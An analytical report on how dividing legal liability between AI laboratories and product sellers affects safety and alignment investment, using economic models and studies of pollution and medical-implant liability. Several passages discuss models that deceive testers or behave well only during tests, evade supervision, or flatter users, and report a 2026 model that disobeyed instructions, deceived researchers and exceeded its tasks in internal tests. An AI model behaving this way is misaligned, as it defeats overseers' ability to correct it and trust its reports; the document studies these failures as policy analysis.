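The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk products somewhat resemble a minimum safety standard for the seller alone, since the seller must get the triage assistant assessed while the laboratory mainly has to supply information and access. But much of what the Act requires is paperwork and procedure, rather than a level of safety as the theoretical model defines it. The model's result is a good reason to put some requirements on the laboratory, but it does not imply that the Act will make products less safe.

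### Why Tsoy finds no backfire

Tsoy also finds that a minimum level of safety for the finished product never reduces the developer's investment and sometimes increases it.

The difference comes mainly from when the companies agree on money. In Laufer and colleagues' game, they agree on shares first, so a developer that does less keeps its share while the seller pays for the extra work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer has trained the model. A seller that has to meet the minimum can work out how much training is left and pay less for a model that needs more, so the developer loses money by cutting back.

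Tsoy's timing fits the triage contractor better, because the contractor buys a model that already exists. A company that commissions a custom model under a revenue-sharing contract is closer to the other case. But Tsoy's timing protects safety only if the seller can tell how much work the developer left undone.

### Sellers that cannot pay

Free bargaining also fails when the liable company is too poor to pay for the accidents it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a company with $30,000 that faces a possible liability of $100,000. The company will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is all it can lose.

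Suppose such a company sells an AI product that has a 10% chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm, and a better-trained model would halve that chance. The better model would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year but save the seller only $1,500. Suppose also that the laboratory has 1,000 such customers and the training costs $2.5 million a year. The customers would pay at most $1.5 million a year for it, so the laboratory wouldn't do it, even though it would prevent $5 million of expected harm. If the laboratory were liable and had enough money, it would do the training to save itself the $5 million.

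A laboratory that nobody can sue may even prefer poor customers. A rich seller would subtract $10,000 a year in expected accident costs from what it would pay for the original model. The seller with $30,000 would subtract only $3,000, so it could offer the laboratory more.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) reports that companies selling AI legal services are often early-stage and thinly funded, and that they frequently limit their liability by contract.

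The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, in which a company pays only if it was careless. Shavell explains that proper care then removes the company's liability completely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. In the example, a seller that counted as careful because it used the better model would save the full $3,000 a year. That is more than its $2,500 share of the training cost, so it would buy the better model. The EU's strict liability rule is easier on victims, but it gives a seller with little money less reason to pay for safety. However, a negligence rule requires judges to decide which models a careful company would use, and they may not be good at this.

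Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the insurance has to be compulsory because a company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have to pay. When the company must buy insurance and the premium reflects its risk, it pays for expected accidents in advance.

Requiring full insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell how careful the company is. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $200 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause $1 billion of damage. If the company has to insure the full amount and its premium does not depend on how well it trains its staff, it may train them less than it would with its own $200 million at risk. An insurer would have similar trouble judging whether a laboratory had trained a model well. Unlike the contractor, though, the insurer would see claims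 from many sellers and might notice that products built on one model caused more of them.

Hiring another company to take responsibility can create the same problem. Pommey studies a company that hires a contractor to prevent accidents, when the contractor may be unable to pay a fine. Suppose the total fine is €1 million and the contractor has €100,000. If the regulator fines only the company, the two pay a total of €1 million. If it divides the fine equally, they pay €600,000, because the contractor can pay only €100,000 of its half. If it fines only the contractor, they pay €100,000. The more of the fine the regulator puts on the contractor, the less effort goes into prevention, so Pommey recommends putting all of it on the company.

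This is a strong argument against letting a company pass its legal responsibility to a poorly funded legal manufacturer, but it assumes that the hiring company can pay. If both companies might be insolvent, Pommey finds that a roughly equal division of liability works best, with somewhat more on the richer one. Otherwise they can write their contract so that, after an accident, the money is with whichever company the regulator holds less liable.

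### Safety that buyers cannot see

A contractor won't pay extra for training whose effects it cannot detect. Suppose one model makes a serious triage mistake in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a better-trained model makes one in 1 of every 5,000. The first has about a 74% chance of making no serious mistakes in 300 test conversations, and the second has about a 94% chance. A contractor that sees no serious mistakes in the test therefore learns very little about which model it has. But over a year of 100,000 conversations, the first model would make 80 more serious mistakes than the second.

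In Tsoy's model, everyone knows how much safety training the developer has done. If the sellers didn't know, the developer's fee could not depend on it, and the developer would have little reason to do more than the minimum. A weak rule for sellers could then backfire even if the companies negotiated after training, because the developer could do less safety training without lowering its fee.

Experience helps buyers only partly. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose whether to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. They learned over time, but still used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial information about the systems helped them avoid the bad ones. The experiment concerned performance, and buyers would probably learn about rare safety faults more slowly, because most buyers would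 never see one.

The laboratory could partly solve this problem by promising to pay for accidents. If it has to reimburse the contractor for the model's mistakes, it has a reason to train the model well even if nobody can observe the training. The promise also costs a careful laboratory less than a careless one, so willingness to make it is a sign of quality. A cap on the laboratory's liability removes much of this benefit.

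A cap matters much less when the contractor can tell how safe the model is, because the contractor can then pay less for a less safe one. Some limit on reimbursement is also sensible, because a contractor reimbursed for every accident would have little reason to write a good system prompt.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The laboratory and the contractor bargain only over costs that one of them expects to pay. If one in five injured patients recovers damages, an accident that does €1 million of harm costs the companies €200,000 on average. Neither has a reason to act as if the accident cost €1 million, however they divide the €200,000. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* argues that proving liability in an individual case often costs too much, so many injured customers get nothing and careless companies escape liability.

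Some victims have never used the product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people shown in intimate images made with AI without their consent. They suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price does not include.

This failure would exist even if one company trained the model, sold the product and was liable for everything. Reuniting liability and control would not fix it unless victims could also enforce their claims.

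In another of Tsoy's extensions, counting uncompensated harm can lower the best level of safety investment, because safer products are cheaper to supply and companies sell more of them. If training can prevent only a small part of the harm, the extra sales may do more damage than the training avoids.

### Which failures matter most for alignment work?

Alignment work is harder to fund through prices than most safety work because its benefits may never be noticeable in any single product. Suppose a model's tendency to agree with users causes one extra serious injury in every 200,000 conversations. A seller with 100,000 conversations a year would see one such injury every two years, and could reasonably attribute it to bad luck or an unusual patient. If 2,000 sellers of that size used the model, the tendency would cause 1,000 serious injuries a year.

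The laboratory could reduce those injuries by training the tendency out, but no single seller has much reason to ask for it. The patients would also have trouble proving that the model's training had injured them. Even a seller with plenty of money and an uncapped contract would not pay to remove a fault it had not noticed. For everyday alignment faults, the most serious failures are therefore probably that buyers cannot see the fault and victims cannot trace their injuries to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

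Customer demand funds some alignment work. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to follow instructions, and will notice if it deletes the wrong folder. But customers may like other faults. For example, a patient with chest pain may give an assistant a high rating for wrongly telling him that he only has indigestion.

Companies have even less reason to pay for research into whether a model deceives the people testing it. If the research prevents an accident, no seller can measure how much money that saved. If a laboratory publishes its methods, its competitors benefit without paying. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a laboratory can also lose customers if it delays a release for more tests.

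Neither formal model represents this kind of work well. Tsoy treats safety as training data that steadily makes accidents less frequent, and Laufer and colleagues treat it as a quantity that both companies and the regulator can observe. The models are more informative about a chatbot that gives unqualified legal advice than about an AI system that behaves well only during tests.

Regulating the laboratory directly avoids several of these problems, because it does not depend on a patient suing or a seller noticing a pattern. But the regulator must know what to require, and Shavell identifies limited knowledge as the main weakness of regulation. This weakness is severe for alignment, because researchers do not yet agree on how to measure many of the relevant faults. A modest start would be to require laboratories to run a few standard tests, for example of how often a model gives in to users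 who are wrong, and publish the results so that contractors can compare models before choosing one.

### Accidents too large for anyone to pay for

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, so it does not support the idea that dividing liability is harmless when an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon.

The judgment-proof problem becomes much more important for harm on that scale, because even the laboratory could not pay. Making the laboratory liable would still put far more money at risk than making a small contractor liable, but much less than the possible damage. An article in Lawfare proposes that the leading AI companies should jointly cover catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. But each company would then pay only part of the cost of its own disaster, which might make it less careful if the others could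 not monitor it well, as insurance might for Shavell's electricity company.

Legal scholars disagree about how much liability can achieve here. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks that other people bear.

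A post published by LawAI summarises Weil's proposal to award punitive damages after a near miss, meaning a smaller accident associated with a possible disaster. If one $1 trillion disaster happened for every 1,000 near misses of a certain kind, a court could add $1 billion to the damages for each near miss. The laboratory would then pay for the risk in instalments it could afford. The post acknowledges that this fails if a disaster is likely to come without near misses first, and that courts could not sensibly hold one laboratory responsible for harm that results when its progress pushes competitors to hurry.

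A laboratory might also learn to prevent the near misses but leave the underlying danger in place. For instance, it could train a model to stop making small, visible attempts to avoid supervision without making it any safer when the stakes are high. In an online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this objection and answers that the extra damages should be largest where preventing the smaller accident would also do most to prevent the larger one. A court would need good evidence of how the two accidents are connected, and that evidence may not exist for a new kind of model.

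The extra damages would also have to fall on the laboratory. If a court ordered a contractor to pay $1 billion, the contractor would go bankrupt, and the same model would keep running in every other company's products.

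## What happened to safety in industries where liability was moved?

In theory, a company that controls a danger will do less to prevent harm if another company has to pay for it, especially if the other company can't pay in full. Economists have tested this on chemical companies and makers of medical implants. They looked for events that changed some companies' liability but not others', and compared the two groups before and after each event.

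### Giving dangerous work to small companies

In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large American company, subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied sold it raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped nearby traffic. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid, according to Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*.

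*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines whether liability was leading many large companies to leave dangerous work to small ones. Some hazards make workers ill long after exposure, when a small employer may no longer exist, so a large company can protect its assets by leaving the dangerous step to such an employer. American liability rules changed in the early 1970s, and Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms across the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They link the new rules to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries, and suggest that large companies were shedding hazardous work to avoid liability.

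But they counted companies, not injuries. More small companies may enter an industry because large ones are handing over dangerous work, or because higher liability has changed prices and made room for new competitors. We can't tell from the number of companies which explanation is right, and neither explanation would establish whether the work became more dangerous.

*Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, came closer by also looking at how companies organised production. Companies that faced liability for exposing workers to hazardous materials were less likely to keep successive stages of production in-house, and small firms did more of the work. This supports the first explanation, though Ringleb worked on both studies.

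Alberini and Austin measured harm directly, using reports of toxic spills from 1987 to 1995. Over that period, the number of states that made polluters pay for clean-ups without proof of carelessness rose from 27 to 40. These laws did not seem to help until Alberini and Austin allowed for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt them. With that adjustment, they found that the laws made spills less severe. They also found signs that large companies were leaving riskier processes to small ones. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that small firms may have specialised in riskier work without becoming more numerous. So liability seems to have improved safety overall, even though some of the risk moved to companies that could not pay for the harm.

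### Protecting parent companies from clean-up costs

A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v Bestfoods*, allowed a more direct test. The federal Superfund law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay for cleaning them up, which costs $43 million on average for sites on the National Priorities List. If a subsidiary could not pay, the EPA could try to recover the money from its parent company. Before 1998, courts in some parts of the country held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. The Supreme Court rejected both standards and ruled that a parent was liable only if it had operated the polluting plant itself or had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. A parent could still appoint the subsidiary's directors and approve its budget without becoming liable.

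The ruling therefore let a parent decide how much its subsidiary spent on preventing pollution, while protecting the parent from much of the cost if the subsidiary spent too little. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in regions where parents gained this protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. About half of the plants were in the first group. The EPA data covered plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003.

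In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants, relative to the others (Akey and Appel, 2021). Output and employment did not noticeably change, so higher production does not explain the increase.

The plants were doing less to prevent pollution. They reported improvements to the production process, such as better equipment or piping, 15% to 17% less often according to the 2020 paper's introduction, and 16% to 35% less often according to its detailed results. These figures don't measure how much the plants spent. Akey and Appel found no change in operating practices such as record-keeping and maintenance schedules, so an inspector who checked only those would have missed the decline.

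Other findings suggest that liability was the cause. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling could not have affected, did not pollute more. The increase came from subsidiaries with poor credit records. The judgment-proof theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

The statistical method is the weakest part of the study. Most of the observations showed no ground emissions, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel used the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds. On that scale, an increase from zero to ten pounds counts slightly more than an increase from 10,000 to 100,000. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that this kind of regression can get the direction of an effect wrong. According to *Poisson Regression*, a teaching page, they reanalysed six existing results with that method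 and the direction changed in three.

Some of Akey and Appel's own checks support their estimate. They found a similar increase, of 7.5% to 9.6%, among plants that already reported ground emissions before the ruling, and adding 1,000 pounds instead of one made little difference. But the estimate has shrunk from the 10% in an earlier draft (Akey and Appel 2018). The evidence that plants polluted more is fairly good, but the exact percentage is less certain.

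### Making suppliers liable for implants

Liability can also drive a supplier out of a market. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons liked its product until they noticed that implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients sought compensation from DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a plastic for the implants.

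Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont over jaw implants that each contained five cents' worth of its material. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

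DuPont stopped supplying materials for all permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, withdrew in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a simple model. Suppose a material costs almost nothing to make, and the most that implant makers would pay for a unit varies evenly between nothing and $1. The supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half of them buy at that price. If each sale also brings expected legal costs of 50 cents, the supplier charges 75 cents and only a quarter buy. If expected legal costs exceed $1 per sale, the supplier cannot make money at any price, so it leaves the market.

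A study of the effect on innovation compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patenting was 36% lower than if it had kept pace with other devices. By the same comparison, applications to sell high-risk implants fell by about half. Foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, cut their patenting much less. Patents for the plastics did not fall, probably because suppliers earned nearly all their money elsewhere.

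In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if their material was not defective and they took no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Within four or five years, implant patenting by US companies had recovered to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence "only suggestive", because implant makers had also looked for new suppliers and offered existing ones insurance and promises of reimbursement.

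The 36% figure comes from the 2019 draft, but Galasso and Luo reached the same overall conclusion in the published article (2022). The larger problem is that patents measure innovation, not safety. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits, but this does not fully count the injuries patients may have avoided, since some of those implants might have failed as badly as Vitek's.

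Lawsuits against device makers seem to have had narrower effects. In a follow-up, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) found that defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new products of the kind involved in the lawsuits, but there was no similar decline for other kinds of device, and patenting did not slow. A supplier's withdrawal probably does more damage because many different devices depend on the same material.

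### How similar are pollution and implants to AI?

An AI laboratory's business is much like DuPont's. It sells a general-purpose product to thousands of customers, many of them too small to pay for a serious accident, and earns little from each. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw. If courts made the laboratory in the triage example pay for patients' heart attacks, it might forbid medical uses of its model instead of improving the model. If little of its revenue came from medicine, its research could continue as before, as DuPont's did.

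But a model affects the final product much more than DuPont's plastic did. Vitek designed the jaw implant, and DuPont probably could not have prevented the implant's failures except by refusing to sell the plastic. A language model writes the dangerous advice itself, and the laboratory can retrain it. Liability is therefore more likely to make a model safer than it was to make the plastic safer.

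A laboratory would also find it harder than DuPont did to withdraw completely. DuPont could refuse an order from an implant maker, but people will ask a general chatbot about chest pain even if its developer bans medical products. If the laboratory cut off the triage assistant, some patients might use the laboratory's own chatbot instead, without the contractor's filters or the clinics' guidelines.

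Unlike the laboratory, the parents in the pollution study owned the polluting companies, so they benefited directly when a subsidiary saved money on safety. The laboratory and the contractor are separate companies that have to agree on a price, and the contractor could pay for a safer model if it could recognise one. A safer model is harder to recognise than a cleaner factory, because pollution can be measured in pounds and there is no similar unit for deception. A laboratory could therefore cut its alignment work for a long time before anyone outside noticed. Because of these differences, the 5% to 9% estimate should not be applied to AI.

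The early studies of small firms are the hardest to apply. Many small companies sell products built on a few laboratories' models, but this is mostly because training an advanced model is so expensive, so their number isn't evidence that laboratories are avoiding liability. The Kepone case is closer to that of the hired legal manufacturer, except that Life Sciences ran the plant itself, while the hired manufacturer takes on responsibility for software that somebody else runs.

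Both American liability rules also give the more powerful company a reason not to get involved. A parent company is safer from liability if it stays out of its subsidiary's plant, and a supplier can lose its exemption by helping to test an implant. A similar exemption for AI would discourage the laboratory, which knows the model best, from helping the contractor test the triage assistant.

### What else makes developers do alignment work?

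None of these studies concerns AI developers, which have reasons besides liability to make their models safer. One is direct regulation. The EU AI Act, for example, requires the developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks, no matter who sells the final product. But regulation may not fully replace liability. After *Bestfoods*, American plants polluted more even though they still had to follow federal rules on waste disposal.

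A developer may also worry about its reputation, especially when the public knows whose model caused the harm, as with FoloToy's teddy bear, where news reports named OpenAI. A white-labelled product can hide the developer's name, so the clinic group might get all the bad publicity for the triage assistant's mistake.

Large customers can refuse to buy a model until the developer fixes it, a threat the triage contractor cannot realistically make. But like smaller customers, they are likely to push hardest for fixes to faults that disrupt their own business.

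The developer's staff may be the first to notice a less visible problem, such as a model that behaves well only during tests. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their threats to resign can influence managers. But managers can still overrule them, and outsiders may never hear about the dispute.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before any other company could build a product on it. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which had been due in October and "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The New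 York Times also reported that it had failed to meet safety standards (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

No seller had complained about GPT-6.1 Astra and no customer had been able to sue over it, so the case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release over an alignment failure it found itself. But the sacrifice was limited. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it still had that model to sell.

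It is harder to tell why OpenAI made this decision, because any of several reasons might have been enough. It sells ChatGPT under its own name, so it could have faced lawsuits as the seller too. The European Commission had warned earlier that month that it could recall models in extreme cases. The faults were also bad for business. OpenAI expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, and few customers want to leave an agent alone if it exceeds its instructions.

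A single cancelled release also cannot show how developers treat less obvious faults. Developers have known for years that their models tend to agree with users, and have kept releasing models with this tendency.
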